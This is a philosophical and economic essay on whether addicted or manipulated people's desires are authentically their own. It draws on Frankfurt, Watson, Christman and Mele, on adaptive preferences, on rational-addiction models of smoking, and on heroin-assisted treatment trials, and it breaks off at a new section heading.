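A desire does not obviously gain authority by being about another desire. Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, pointed out that a person can be a wanton about her second-order desires too. Suppose that Clara sometimes wants to go on wanting the drug and sometimes wants to be rid of the craving, and does not care which of these wishes prevails. Her second-order desires then only add to the number of competing desires. She could have a third-order desire for one of them to prevail, but we could ask again why that desire should have authority.

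Frankfurt foresaw the regress and replied that when a person identifies "decisively" with a desire, no question about higher levels of desire remains. Watson finds this arbitrary if it means only that she refuses to consider any higher level. If it means something more, then her commitment matters rather than the levels, since a person can commit herself to a course of action without forming any desire about her desires.

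The word "identify" also causes problems. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003), it can mean either acknowledging a desire as part of oneself or approving of it. People can acknowledge an addiction without approving of it, so acknowledgment is too weak a test. But approval is too strong a test, because people also disapprove of many traits that are authentically theirs.

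Watson's point has a counterpart in the arithmetic of evidence. Suppose that Clara would be 90% likely to want the drug if it were good for her and 20% likely if it were bad. Suppose also that her endorsement is an independent sign with the same likelihoods. An observer who started at 50% would then move to

(0.9 × 0.9) / (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2) = 0.81 / 0.85 ≈ 95%,

compared with 82% after learning only that she wants it. But if she endorses the craving simply because she has it, the endorsement adds nothing and the figure stays at 82%. Further levels of approval would not raise it either, if they all had the same cause.

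Watson distinguishes what a person wants from what she values. A mother may have a sudden urge to drown her bawling child in the bath without valuing the child's death at all. On his account, a person's values are the aims and principles she would say, in a cool moment and without deceiving herself, make up a good and defensible life. An action is unfree when the desire behind it operates independently of those values. So the unwilling addict is unfree because he sees no sufficient reason to take the drug, whether or not he has any desires about his craving.

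This test can be applied to Clara only when neither the drug nor her desire for it is affecting her judgment, and there may be no such time. Watson notices that some desires affect a person's judgment while they last, so that she thinks a thing worthwhile only when she wants it, and that drugs and alcohol can have a similar effect. A person can normally discover this by comparing what she thinks before and after. But Clara has taken the drug every evening for ten years, and by the following afternoon she is starting to want it again. She would learn more from a month without it, although sensitisation can last longer than that. Until then, Watson's test cannot settle whether she values the drug or only wants it.

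A drug that altered all of her values would raise a further problem, because she would have no old values left on which to base an objection to the new ones. As Watson observes, a person can disown some of her values only from the standpoint of others she holds.

### When the influence also produces the endorsement

At the end of her month in captivity, Anna said only that she wanted more heroin. Suppose the captor had used a stronger drug that also made her glad to want heroin. She would then be a willing addict, and on Frankfurt's test the craving would be her own. Hyun (1999), in *Individual Autonomy and Authenticity*, objects that endorsement tests cannot guarantee that a choice expresses a person's autonomy, because indoctrination may have produced her higher-order desires too. A similar worry, called brainwashing, arises about patients who approve of a treatment after it has changed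 them.

Frankfurt considers a case in which one person deliberately turns another into a willing addict. He holds that both may be fully responsible when the addict takes the drug, just as two people who flick separate switches at the same moment may each be fully responsible for turning on a light. This view at least leaves Anna's captor without an excuse, but it still treats her enthusiasm as entirely her own, which most people will find hard to believe.

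A test of whether the desire fits with the rest of her character would not detect thorough conditioning if it covered only her current desires. Christman (1991), in *Autonomy and Personal History*, argues that such conditioning can produce a perfectly coherent set of desires, and that even a whole life can be coherent because the person keeps following her brainwashers' directions.

### Asking how the desire arose

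John Christman's alternative, which started from the higher-order theories of Frankfurt and Gerald Dworkin, was to add the person's history. Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes his conditions. In slightly simplified form, a person is autonomous with respect to a desire if:

- she did not resist its development while attending to that process, or would not have resisted if she had attended to it;
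- her lack of resistance did not come from factors that inhibit self-reflection;
- her reflection is at least minimally rational and involves no self-deception.

Anna fails the first condition because she resisted. Clara never attended to the process, so her case depends on whether she would have resisted if she had. She dreaded dependence, so she presumably would have, and if so her craving fails as well.

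Christman later changed the test. In the newer version, as *Beyond History* (Weimer 2009) describes it, a desire is autonomous only if the person would not feel alienated from it after sustained critical reflection in light of how it arose. Clara now passes, because when someone explains exactly how the prescription produced her craving, she shrugs and says she was lucky. The newer test concerns her reaction once she has the craving, rather than how she would have reacted while it was growing.

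Both versions rely on an imagined reaction. Christman (1993), in *Defending Historical Autonomy*, concedes that such a reaction could depend on irrelevant accidents, and that people may judge a desire and its origin differently. Someone can love playing the piano and hate the way a crotchety teacher taught her. Similarly, Clara could be furious with her surgeon and still be glad of the drug.

Christman argues against listing bad processes and ignoring the person's attitude to them because, for any process on the list, one can imagine a person who autonomously wants it to shape her choices. Alfred Mele's character Alice is such a person. In Weimer's retelling, she studies addiction and decides, after careful reflection, to make herself addicted to heroin so that she can experience it directly. Later she learns that the experiment is more dangerous than she thought and judges that she should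 get rid of the desire at once, but she can't. So a good origin is not enough either, since Alice developed the desire autonomously and is now stuck with it against her own judgment.

Weimer adds a second experimenter, Beth. She has the willpower and the access to treatment that she would need to quit, if only she judged it best to quit. But heroin has destroyed her ability to think rationally about the question, and she never raises it. Weimer concludes that she is just as stuck as Alice. To remain autonomous, a person must be able to recognise evidence that one of her attitudes needs review, review it rationally, and act on the result. (The legal test of decision-making capacity is narrower, since it concerns her ability to make one particular decision.)

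This is compatible with attitudes that a person cannot drop at will. Martin Luther reportedly said that he could do no other than stand by his beliefs, and nobody infers that the beliefs were not his. Weimer asks us to imagine that, the evening before, Luther saw reliable proof that a rebellious translator had inserted the biblical passages he relied on. If Luther could not have taken this in, or could not have changed his mind because of it, we might begin to doubt that he governed his own convictions.

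The same question applies to Clara. Suppose her doctor finds that the drug is damaging her heart. If she would weigh the news and reduce her dose, she has the kind of control that Weimer requires, but if she would explain the news away, she is closer to Beth. She could be content on an ordinary evening in either case.

### Values implanted overnight

Mele's best-known cases are more drastic. Cyr, in *Review of Alfred Mele's Manipulated Agents*, quotes one about Sally, who was self-centred and rather cruel as a teenager but worked hard to become one of the gentlest people on Earth. While she sleeps, a team of psychologists erases her values and implants those of a killer. She wakes with a desire to murder her neighbour George. Her memory is intact, so the desire surprises her, but on reflection she finds that it fits her values and sees no good reason to resist it. She kills him that afternoon,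 and that night the psychologists change her back to how she was.

Sally satisfies Frankfurt's conditions, since she wants the murderous desire to move her and has no reservations about it. Mele nevertheless judges that she is not morally responsible for the killing, and Cyr notes that most participants in studies of similar cases seem to agree. *Manipulated Agents* (Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews) describes a reverse case in which manipulation leads a cruel man to do something good. Mele likewise denies that the man deserves credit for it.

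These cases are about blame and praise, but they matter for welfare too. For one afternoon, Sally wholeheartedly wanted to kill George, but it is hard to believe that this made killing him good for her.

In an earlier book, Mele explained what goes wrong in terms of bypassing. Weimer sets out the idea. A person is under compulsion to have an attitude if she acquired it in a way that bypassed her capacities for controlling her own mental life, such as the ability to assess and revise her values, and if she is now practically unable to shed it. Mele means by this, roughly, that she can neither eradicate it nor weaken it much over the period in question. There are exceptions. Bypassing does not count if she arranged it herself, or if she has, or used to have, other attitudes that support the new one. Those supporting attitudes must not be unsheddable products of unwanted bypassing themselves.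 (Mele has since dropped the notion of unsheddable values from his conditions for moral responsibility.)

Clara's craving came from the drug's effect on her brain, not from any judgment of hers, so it looks compelled if she cannot now shed it. Her present gladness about the craving does not change this if the drug produced the gladness too and she cannot shed that either. But if she has valued a calm life above an exciting one since long before the operation, the exception applies, and the craving may count as hers despite how it arose. Looking for such a value seems sensible because the drug did not create it.

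### How implantation differs from upbringing

Parents also give children values that the children did not choose. In *Carving a Life from Legacy*, Cyr (2018) uses this fact to defend Frankfurt. Everyone begins life as an agent with a character they had no control over. If acting from such a character ruled out free will, nobody could ever acquire free will.

Cyr illustrates the point with Greg Egan's story "Reasons to Be Cheerful", in which brain damage has left a man unable to enjoy anything. A doctor gives him a neural prosthesis based on the brains of 4,000 dead men, and software to adjust his own tastes. He decides to crave fruit instead of junk food, and later adjusts himself to fall in love with a woman who comes into his bookshop. This seems artificial to him at first, but he eventually decides that everyone has to make a life out of what their ancestors left them, and that he has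 only had to look at the details more closely.

Having a starting point one did not choose is still different from having someone overwrite what one has made of oneself. Mele appeals to this difference to explain why Sally is not responsible. She had a good character, she was partly responsible for it, and it ruled out killing George. A newborn has no such character to reverse and hardly any capacity for self-control to bypass.

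This excuses ordinary parents, but it may also excuse some terrible ones. In *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases*, De Marco and Cyr (2024) discuss Gideon Yaffe's example of someone who confines a child to a dark room from a very early age to make him docile towards a monarch. If the child never developed the relevant capacities, it is unclear what his captor bypassed. Yaffe argues that a manipulator leaves his victim fewer possible lives than bad luck would, because he watches the victim and steers him back whenever he strays.

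On views like Yaffe's, the trouble is that another agent has shaped the victim. These views have difficulty explaining the case of Natalie, a woman as gentle as Sally until a freak electromagnetic storm changes her overnight in much the same way. Many people think she is no more responsible than Sally for the murder that follows, though nobody manipulated her. Nobody was trying to make Clara crave the drug either.

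But bypassing is not always serious. In another of Mele's cases, which De Marco and Cyr retell, Carl has resolved to stop eating snacks. About once a day, a manipulator uses subliminal messages to give him an urge to snack that he can resist, and he gives in about 5% of the time. It would be odd if his responsibility for those snacks depended on whether the urge came from a subliminal message or arose in the usual way.

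Sripada, in *What Makes a Manipulated Agent Unfree?*, describes two rival explanations of why manipulated people seem unfree: they lack ultimate control over what they do, or manipulation has damaged their psychological capacities. If ultimate control were what mattered, shaping a child's desires through upbringing would be as bad as implanting desires in someone, because no child has ultimate control. Damage to psychological capacities comes in degrees, and a loving upbringing may cause none.

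Such damage, whatever its cause, also weakens a person's approval as evidence. A girl whose parents taught her to love the violin can ordinarily notice if it starts to make her miserable. If she has lost that ability, her love of the violin is very weak evidence that it is good for her.

### Whether the changed person can judge the change

Christman's newer condition relies on the reflection of a person whom the influence has already altered, so his own earlier objection to Robert Young seems to apply to it. Young proposed that people are autonomous if, once they learn how they acquired their desires, they can either get free of those they would prefer not to have or identify with them. Christman objected that the conditioning might be so strong that people identify with a desire even after they learn its source.

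He can reply that such reflection does not count, because the conditioning has distorted it. But Weimer observes that a manipulator can leave his victim's ability to reflect undamaged and make the new values so central that she judges everything else by them. In one version of Sally's story, she concludes that morality is a system by and for weaklings and that she has finally seen through it. If she learned what the psychologists had done, she might thank them, and her reasoning would start from the implanted values and contain no obvious mistake.

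A person's earlier preferences are generally no more reliable, since people can come to love things they once had no wish to try. Clara's old dread of dependence may have been wise, or it may have come from stories about people whose lives were nothing like hers.

The conflict between the tests is clearest if we hold Clara's present life fixed and vary only her past. Suppose that in each case she is glad of the drug, cannot give it up, and would still be glad of it after learning where her craving came from. Suppose also that she has no older values that support the craving.

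| Test | She studied the drug and chose dependence | Her prescription led to it unnoticed | A captor injected her by force |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| She endorses the desire now | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| She would not have resisted its development | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| She accepts it after learning its history | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| It is not an unsheddable product of unwanted bypassing | Passes | Fails | Fails |
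| No manipulator produced it | Passes | Passes | Fails |

Clara's evenings are the same in all three columns. If the drug benefits her when she chose it, it is hard to see how a different past could stop it from benefiting her now. A desire theorist might say that it cannot, and that we hesitate over the captive because of what the captor did to her. Her past matters much more obviously to permission, because consent is supposed to give her control over what other people do to her, and the captor took that control away. So tests of origin may be better for deciding whether a preference gives permission than whether satisfying it benefits the person.

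### The fox and the grapes

Preferences can also change because of what a person cannot have. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) introduces what it calls adaptive preferences with the fable of a fox who fails to reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. If welfare is the satisfaction of preferences, keeping the grapes from the fox does him no harm, since he no longer wants them. Yet he stopped wanting them only because he could not get them. He may even be pleased to have no taste for sour fruit, in which case he endorses his preference.

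Elster distinguishes this unconscious adjustment from that of a Stoic who deliberately trains herself to want only what is within reach. He also suggests that necessity cannot have shaped a person's wish if she is free to do what she wants and equally free not to do it. By this test, if Clara could stop taking the drug and doesn't, her preference is not sour grapes. But if she tried to stop twice, failed, and only afterward began to say that sober people are dull, her preference would look very much like sour grapes.

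Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum showed how much this matters for people in poverty. Sen argued that people in lasting deprivation often learn to want little and to take pleasure in small things, so a measure based on desire makes their deprivation look slight. He cited a 1944 survey in Singur, near Calcutta, taken a year after the Bengal famine. Nearly half of the widowers but hardly any of the widows described themselves as ill or in indifferent health, though there was little reason to think the widows were healthier.

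Nussbaum, in *Women and Human Development* (2000), describes malnourished women in Andhra Pradesh who had no reliable supply of clean water and expressed no anger about it until a government programme encouraged them to see their situation differently. She does not think adaptation always discredits a preference. Children who wish they could fly like birds eventually give up the wish, and they are probably better off without it. To tell good adaptations from bad ones, she relies on a list of capabilities that everyone should have, including bodily health and bodily integrity, so her test depends partly on an objective account of what people need.

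Serene Khader, in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), warns against assuming that people with adaptive preferences have stopped thinking for themselves. A woman who gives her husband the larger share of the food may know that she is hungry and that she depends on his goodwill. Her choice may be a reasonable response to bad options, and it does not show that she cares little about her health. Khader reserves the phrase "inappropriately adaptive" for preferences that conflict with a person's basic flourishing, that formed in conditions bad for flourishing, and that she would probably give up in better ones. Even then, Khader wants development workers to discuss the preferences with the people who hold them before trying to change anything.

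Elizabeth Barnes makes a related complaint about disability in *The Minority Body* (2016). Many disabled people say they are content to be disabled, and others explain this away as adaptation. Barnes replies that everybody adapts to their circumstances, so the explanation discredits disabled people's testimony only if one already assumes that disability is bad for them. A bigot could use the same reasoning to dismiss gay people who say they are happy to be gay. Explaining the testimony away is also insulting, because it treats what a whole group says about its own life as worthless.

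Clara could make the same complaint. She has her work, her friends and, as far as anyone knows, her health, so her preference does not obviously conflict with her basic flourishing. Someone who discounts her testimony simply because addiction is bad has assumed the answer. But there is still reason to be cautious about it, because sensitisation can make wanting outgrow enjoyment, and scientists can describe how this happens without supposing that the drug is bad for her. One would have to find out whether it has happened to Clara.

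It would help to know how selective Clara's approval is. A disabled person who is content with her life may still complain about pain, inaccessible trains and other people's pity, which suggests that she does not approve of everything that happens to her. Clara may likewise grumble about constipation and trips to the pharmacy, and she may once have given up a sleeping pill because it made her slow at work. If so, her gladness about the opioid deserves some weight. It deserves much less if she has never found fault with the drug, even in the winter when it made her too drowsy to drive.

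## Smokers: foreseen addiction, regret and self-imposed limits

Clara did not foresee her dependence, which is one reason to doubt that her craving is her own. People who take up smoking today usually know that nicotine is addictive. If someone foresees an addiction, weighs it and accepts it, nobody has bypassed their judgment, and it is harder to explain why anyone should discount what they later want. Economists have turned this idea into a precise theory and tested it mostly on smokers.

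### Addiction as a plan

Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, claim that even strong addictions are usually rational. They mean that addicts look ahead and choose consistently, from preferences that do not change. In their model, a person's utility at any moment depends on ordinary goods (y), her present consumption of the addictive good (c), and a stock (S) that her past consumption has built up:

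utility now = u(y, c, S)

Each dose adds to the stock, which wears off at a rate w:

dS/dt = c − wS

She then chooses what to consume so as to maximise her utility over her whole life of length T, discounting later utility at a rate σ, within what she can afford:

lifetime utility = ∫₀ᵀ e^(−σt) u(y, c, S) dt

If the good is harmful, a larger stock lowers her utility, so the same dose leaves her less well off than it used to. But a larger stock also makes the next dose worth more to her compared with going without. Because she foresees both effects, she weighs the benefit of a dose against its full price, which is the money she pays plus the value of the harm it will do her later.

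Suppose that a smoker called Dora lives for two periods and in each of them either smokes or does not. Smoking costs her 3 per period. It is worth 5 to her if she has never smoked before and 9 if she has, because she now craves it. Having smoked in the first period also costs her 5 in health in the second, whatever she does then. Her utility in each period is

5c + 4cS − 5S − 3c,

where c is 1 if she smokes, and S is 0 in the first period and 1 in the second if she smoked in the first.

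| Dora smokes | First period | Second period | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In both periods | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Only in the first | 2 | −5 | −3 |
| Only in the second | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Never | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Dora does best by smoking in both periods. The full price of smoking in the first is 4, made up of 3 in money and 1 because it lowers her best second-period result from 2 to 1. That is less than the 5 it is worth to her. By the second period she looks thoroughly hooked, since stopping would take her from 1 to −5, but she has made no mistake. If the health cost were 7 instead of 5, the full price would be 6 and she would not smoke in the first period. (She smokes in the second period either way, because the example has no third period in which to suffer for it.)

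In the full model, smoking more now leads a person to smoke more later only if

(σ + 2w) × (how much a unit of stock adds to the value of a dose) > (how fast the harm from further stock grows).

Impatient people have a high σ, so they are more prone to addiction. The model also allows for tipping points. Below a certain stock a person drifts towards abstinence, and above it towards heavy use. Becker and Murphy suggest that a temporary shock, such as a soldier's time in Vietnam, can push someone past the tipping point and leave them addicted long after the stress has ended.

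### What unchanging preferences would show

The same formula describes Dora in both periods, and only her stock has changed. On this view addiction is like thirst. Eating salted fish makes a person want more water, but nobody thinks it changes her values. Smoking likewise hasn't replaced Dora's earlier preferences, so her choice to continue seems to deserve as much deference as any other choice.

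Becker and Murphy accept that many addicts are unhappy, because events like divorce and bereavement often lead people into addiction. But they hold that these people would be even unhappier if someone stopped them using the drug. They also compare smokers who say they want to quit but cannot with single people who say they want to marry but cannot. In their view, both will act when they find a way to make the long-term benefits outweigh the short-term drawbacks.

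Even if all of this is true, it does not help to justify what Anna's captor did. Suppose that someone forces Dora to smoke in the first period. In the second she will ask for cigarettes, because smoking gives her 1 and abstaining gives her −5. Her request is good evidence that, with the stock she now has, smoking is better for her than not smoking. But the best she can now get is 1, and she would have got 2 if no one had forced her to smoke. An addict's wish for the next dose can be rational without showing that the first dose did her any good. In the original example, the choice Dora made with full foresight at the start might justify her addiction, but neither Anna nor Clara made such a choice.

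The standard for unchanging preferences is also very easy to meet. The psychologists replaced Sally's values overnight, but a single fixed formula could describe her before and after if it included a variable for what they did to her. Her "underlying preferences" would then be the same on the day she killed George as on the day before. Becker and Murphy answer a similar complaint by saying that more than language is at stake, since their theory predicts, for example, that people will smoke less now if they expect cigarettes to cost more later. But if such a prediction succeeded, it would show that smokers plan ahead, and people can plan carefully for things that are bad for them. The theory also places no limit on how heavily a rational person may discount the future. Becker and Murphy themselves ask whether someone who largely ignores the consequences of what she does should count as rational.

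Smokers do seem to plan ahead. Americans were smoking about a third fewer cigarettes per person 11 years after the Surgeon General's 1964 report on smoking and health. Gruber and Köszegi ran a sharper test in *Is Addiction “Rational”?* (2001). They recorded when American states passed cigarette tax increases and when the increases took effect, often a month or more later, and used birth records to see how much new mothers smoked. The mothers cut down after a tax increase became law but before it took effect, which is hard to explain if smokers give no thought to the future.

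### Present bias

A person can look ahead and still fail to do what she planned. Gruber and Köszegi keep Becker and Murphy's stock of past consumption but change how the smoker weighs time. Using a formula from the economist David Laibson, they suppose that at time t she maximises

U(t) + β[δU(t+1) + δ²U(t+2) + …],

where δ is an ordinary discount factor and β, which is less than 1, shrinks everything after the present. She is therefore patient about choices that lie ahead of her and impatient about the one she faces now.

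For the version of Dora whose health cost is 7, with β at ½ and δ at 1, smoking in the first period brings a gain of 2 at once and a loss of 3 later. She counts the later loss as only 1.5, so she smokes. The evening before, both the gain and the loss were in the future, so she counted them as 1 and 1.5 and wanted not to smoke. She knew the same facts both times and had taken no drug in between. Present bias can therefore make a person's preferences at different times conflict without any altering influence.

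Gruber and Köszegi use Dora's long-run preferences to judge what is good for her, because she would use these if she voted today on a tax starting tomorrow. A tax of 0.6 would reduce her immediate gain from 2 to 1.4, which is less than 1.5, so she would not smoke in the first period. Her total, calculated without β, would rise from 1 to 1.4 even if the government kept all the revenue. By contrast, a tax can only hurt the consistent Dora with the health cost of 5. A tax of 1.5 would stop her smoking in the first period and reduce her total from 3 to 0.5, or to 2 if the government returned the revenue to her.

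Gruber and Köszegi estimate that each pack costs a smoker $30.45 in lost life, given that smokers die 6.1 years early on average. They assume a mild bias, with β at 0.9 over a month. A tenth of $30.45 is about $3, but the best tax is lower because a smoker who knows her weakness already smokes less today to restrain herself tomorrow. They conclude that the tax should be at least $1 a pack higher than is needed to cover the harm smokers do to others, and higher still for smokers who do not realise they have a problem. They also find a reason to ban smoking in public places, which is that smoking in one setting strengthens the desire to smoke in others. Strict rules in restaurants can therefore partly make up for the lack of rules at home.

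Gruber and Köszegi's evidence for present bias is less direct than their evidence for foresight. Among American high-school seniors who smoked, 56% said that they would not be smoking in five years, but only 31% of that group had quit by then. Among those who smoked more than a pack a day, 74% of those who expected to have stopped were still smoking, compared with 72% of those who expected to continue, so their expectations did not predict who would quit. These results are consistent with smokers not understanding their own bias, but teenagers may simply be bad at predicting what they will do. Gruber and Köszegi acknowledge that they could not find a workable way to distinguish their theory from Becker and Murphy's using data on cigarette consumption.

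### Mistakes that cues set off

Both of these theories assume that a smoker wants the cigarette, on balance, when she lights it. In *From neuroscience to public policy*, Bernheim and Rangel (2005) deny that this is always true. Drawing on research that separates wanting from liking, they argue that addictive drugs disrupt a brain mechanism that forecasts pleasure, so that it predicts far more pleasure than the drug delivers.

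In Bernheim and Rangel's model, a person is always in one of two modes. In the cold mode she chooses what she prefers, which may well be a cigarette. In the hot mode, which a cue such as a smoky bar can trigger, she uses the drug regardless of what she prefers. The more she has used it, the more easily cues put her in the hot mode. She knows this, so she may avoid bars or check into a clinic. They compare hot-mode use to the behaviour of American visitors to London who, out of habit, look left before stepping into the road and get hit by traffic from the right, which nobody takes as evidence that they wanted to be hit.

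If this theory is correct, a tax does little for Dora. Once a cue has set her off, she will pay whatever the cigarettes cost. The tax mostly deters smoking that she has thought about and wants to do, and it takes the most money from people unlucky enough to become badly addicted. In Bernheim and Rangel's simulations, which leave out harm to other people, the best policy was to subsidise a heroin-like drug by 11% of its price and a cigarette-like drug by 17%. They call these results preliminary. The cigarette figure deserves particularly little weight, because their simulated smokers hardly respond to price, while real smokers do.

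A ban makes the drug harder to get on impulse than a tax does, but it deters deliberate users more than compulsive ones and turns addicts into criminals. Bernheim and Rangel prefer measures that help people avoid mistakes without taking away their choice, such as limits on advertising and disturbing pictures on cigarette packets. Another is to fill prescriptions for a drug only on the day after the order, so that people have to plan ahead to get it.

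| | Why Dora smokes | A tax for her own good | A ban |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Becker and Murphy | It is worth its full price to her | Harms her | Harms her, like a large price rise |
| Gruber and Köszegi | She gives the present too much weight | Helps her | Helps her if it covers public places |
| Bernheim and Rangel | She prefers to, or a cue makes her | May well harm her | Prevents some mistakes but makes addiction costlier |

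Bernheim and Rangel warn that once their approach lets officials treat a choice as a mistake, officials can also claim to know people's "true" preferences about religion or books. Psychiatrists used to classify homosexuality as a disorder because it departed from a norm, without evidence that anything had gone wrong in how gay people made decisions. Bernheim and Rangel therefore want strong scientific evidence of a malfunction before anyone overrides a choice. They think the evidence about addictive drugs is strong enough in general, but admit that it is very hard to tell whether a particular use is deliberate, so someone who watches Dora light a cigarette learns very little about which mode she is in.

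### Whether taxes make smokers happier

The theories disagree about how smokers fare when the price goes up, so one could test them by asking smokers how happy they are. Gruber and Mullainathan (2002), in *Do Cigarette Taxes Make Smokers Happier?*, used surveys conducted over many years that asked 36,421 Americans and 100,663 Canadians about their happiness. During those years, states and provinces changed their cigarette taxes at different times. A tax changes who smokes, so the researchers could not simply compare smokers before and after a tax rise. Instead, they estimated each person's chance of being a smoker from facts such as age, sex, education and income, then checked whether higher taxes changed the happiness of likely smokers relative to unlikely ones.

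Gruber and Mullainathan found that each extra cent of cigarette tax reduced a predicted smoker's chance of reporting unhappiness by 0.156 percentage points in the United States and 0.048 in Canada. The result held up when they allowed for unemployment, local trends and other taxes. It also did not seem to come from relief among smokers' spouses.

This method has the advantage of not asking people what they think of smoking. A smoker who feels obliged to say that she hates cigarettes has no particular reason to adjust her answer about how happy she is. But the effects are too large to accept at face value. A 10-cent rise in the American tax would cut smoking by about 6% and unhappiness among smokers by about 10%. Gruber and Mullainathan's extrapolation implies that smokers who cut down by 60% would have no unhappiness left. They also calculate that a 50-cent tax would do as much for a smoker's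 happiness as moving from the poorest quarter of the population to the richest. Something else is probably contributing to these figures.

Gruber and Mullainathan also point out that a rational addict might be happier some time after a tax rise. By then she would be past withdrawal and enjoying the benefits, even if they were not worth the withdrawal. To test this, they looked at changes from one Canadian survey to the next. Each extra dollar of tax was associated with a fall in unhappiness of about 4.4 percentage points among the people most likely to smoke, with no clear change among those least likely to. However, the surveys were at least a year apart, which is long enough to get over withdrawal. The study counts somewhat against Becker and Murphy's view and against subsidising cigarettes, but it is far from decisive.

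### Smokers who stake their own money

If Dora's preferences are consistent over time, she has no reason to make smoking more painful for herself, because self-imposed penalties make sense only for someone who expects to act against her own plans. She might buy gum that makes quitting easier, but she would not tear up a dollar bill for every cigarette over her daily limit, as people in one experiment did.

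In *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*, Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010) tested such a penalty in a randomised trial in the Philippines. They offered smokers a savings account called CARES, into which the smokers paid their own money for six months. The smokers then took a urine test for nicotine and cotinine, which the body makes from nicotine. Those who passed got their money back, and those who failed lost it to charity. Unlike a self-binding directive, the account gave nobody the right to stop them smoking.

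Only 11% of the smokers who received the offer accepted it. Those with the offer, whether or not they took it up, were 3 percentage points more likely to pass the test than the control group, and the difference persisted afterward. If the offer made no difference to those who declined it, the account raised the chance of passing by about 27 points (3 divided by 0.11) among those who accepted. But J-PAL's *CARES Commitment Savings for Smoking Cessation in the Philippines*, a summary of the trial, reports that 66% of those who signed up still failed to quit. It adds that nobody knows how much of the effect came from the money at stake and how much from the visits that some clients received from deposit collectors. (Giné and colleagues disclose that Karlan was president of stickK.com, a company offering commitment contracts, and that Zinman advised it on research.)

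Smokers who want to quit may still refuse to bet money on it. A smoker who does not recognise her bias will think she can quit without a penalty, and one who is strongly biased will not want to part with money today. A smoker who expects cues to overwhelm her would be foolish to take the bet, and 66% of those who did take it lost. The low take-up therefore does not prove that most smokers do not really want to quit, or that Becker and Murphy were right to compare them with single people who say that they want to marry.

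A smoker's refusal of the account proves little about whether quitting would benefit her, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose that quitting would benefit half of all smokers, and that 20% of this half would accept the account, compared with 2% of the others. Take-up would then be 11%, as in the trial. There would be a 91% chance that quitting would benefit a smoker who accepted, so acceptance would be fairly good evidence of benefit. For the 89% who refused, the chance would be 45%, only slightly below the initial 50%.

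### What regret proves

Many more smokers say they want to quit than would stake money on quitting. Bernheim and Rangel report that in 2000, 70% of American smokers wanted to stop completely and 41% stopped for at least a day while trying to quit, but only 4.7% managed more than three months. Wanting to quit is different from regretting having started, and that regret can mean either wishing one's present condition were better or thinking the choice to start was a mistake. The consistent Dora gets 1 in the second period and would have got 2 if she had not smoked in the first, so she would be better off now if she had never started. Yet her total is higher because she did start, and she would make the same choice again. An addiction can therefore be perfectly rational even if the addict regrets her present condition.

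According to Bernheim and Rangel, addicts often make the stronger claim that they would have been better off, both in the past and now, if they had not used the drug. Some call it a mistake even while they are using it. If we can believe this, it does contradict Becker and Murphy's account.

Former smokers have experienced life with and without cigarettes, but quitting has shaped their attitudes too. Like the former addicts who might serve as Mill's judges, they have reasons to speak badly of what they gave up. People who were miserable without cigarettes are also more likely to have started again, and a survey would then count them as smokers. So a survey could find that nearly all former smokers are glad they quit even if quitting would be bad for many current smokers.

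Public disapproval affects both smokers and former smokers, partly by informing them. If a woman regrets smoking because she has learned that it shortens people's lives, she is responding to a reason, and her regret is better evidence that smoking was bad for her. But shame can make her sincerely regret smoking whether or not it was bad for her. Foddy and Savulescu's warning about addicts who disown their pleasures therefore applies here, and more strongly as smoking becomes less respectable.

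Nicotine pushes a current smoker towards approving of cigarettes, while other people push her towards condemning them. Either pressure may be stronger, so her stated wish to quit can't simply be treated as credible because it goes against the drug's influence. It deserves more weight if she says it where nobody would think less of her for smoking, or if she backs it with money. For the same reason, a former smoker is unusually credible if she tells disapproving friends that she enjoyed her smoking years and would do it again.

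Even if smokers' regret were reliable, it would not settle what other people may do about it. In a reply to Gruber and Köszegi published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, the author agrees with his future self about not smoking, but wants to choose this freely, not because of a tax. His objection is about whether others may impose the tax, so evidence that it would make him happier does not answer it. The Filipino smokers who lost their deposits had no such complaint, because they had agreed to the penalty beforehand.

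## Heroin prescription: can an addicted person consent to the drug?

The Filipino smokers agreed to something that would help them resist their addiction. In heroin-assisted treatment, doctors ask people addicted to heroin to consent to receiving it. The doctor is offering the same drug that has altered what the patient wants, so the patient's agreement might mean no more than Anna's request for another injection.

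### The treatment and its results

*Randomised trial of heroin maintenance programme for addicts* (Perneger, Giner and colleagues, 1998) describes a clinic that opened in Geneva in 1995. Patients usually came three times a day, injected pharmaceutical heroin themselves, and stayed under observation for about half an hour. They also received counselling, medical care and help with social and legal problems. The clinic accepted only people whose drug use had damaged their health or social lives and who had failed in at least two earlier treatments. On average, participants had injected heroin for 12 years, tried eight treatments and survived four overdoses.

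The trial randomly assigned 27 patients to start heroin treatment at once and 24 to wait six months. Those who waited could have any other treatment in the meantime, and nearly all took methadone, a longer-acting opioid that patients usually swallow. Six months later, 25 of the 27 had completed the heroin programme, on stable doses of about half a gram a day. One of the 27, who had never started the treatment, still used street heroin every day, compared with 10 of the 21 people in the waiting group who answered the question. Monthly income from dealing drugs fell from £1,163 to nothing in the heroin group and rose in the waiting group. Mental health and social functioning also improved more with heroin, but work, housing and physical health did not. The trial was small, relied on what patients reported, and could not separate the effect of the heroin from that of the other services.

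Later trials were larger. *Medical prescription of heroin to treatment resistant heroin addicts* (2003) reports two Dutch trials, with 549 people whom methadone had not helped enough. Some received heroin as well as methadone, and the rest methadone alone. *Policy makers ignoring science and scientists ignoring policy* gives the results after a year. Among people who injected, 55.5% responded to the combination and 31.2% to methadone alone. Among those who inhaled, the figures were 49.7% and 26.9%. For about every four patients given heroin as well, one more responded than would have on methadone alone. In Germany, *Heroin-assisted treatment for opioid dependence* (2007) compared injectable heroin with methadone in 1,015 people. According to *Substitution treatment for opioid addicts in Germany*, about two-thirds of the heroin group were still in treatment after a year. Krieger (2026), in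 *An ethical defense of safer supply*, cites a 2012 review of the randomised trials, in which heroin compared favourably with methadone for keeping people in treatment, reducing street drug use and crime, and improving health.

There is fairly good evidence that prescribed heroin benefits people for whom other treatments have repeatedly failed. This does not show that their consent is valid, since a doctor can benefit a patient who never consented.

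### What a patient must be able to do

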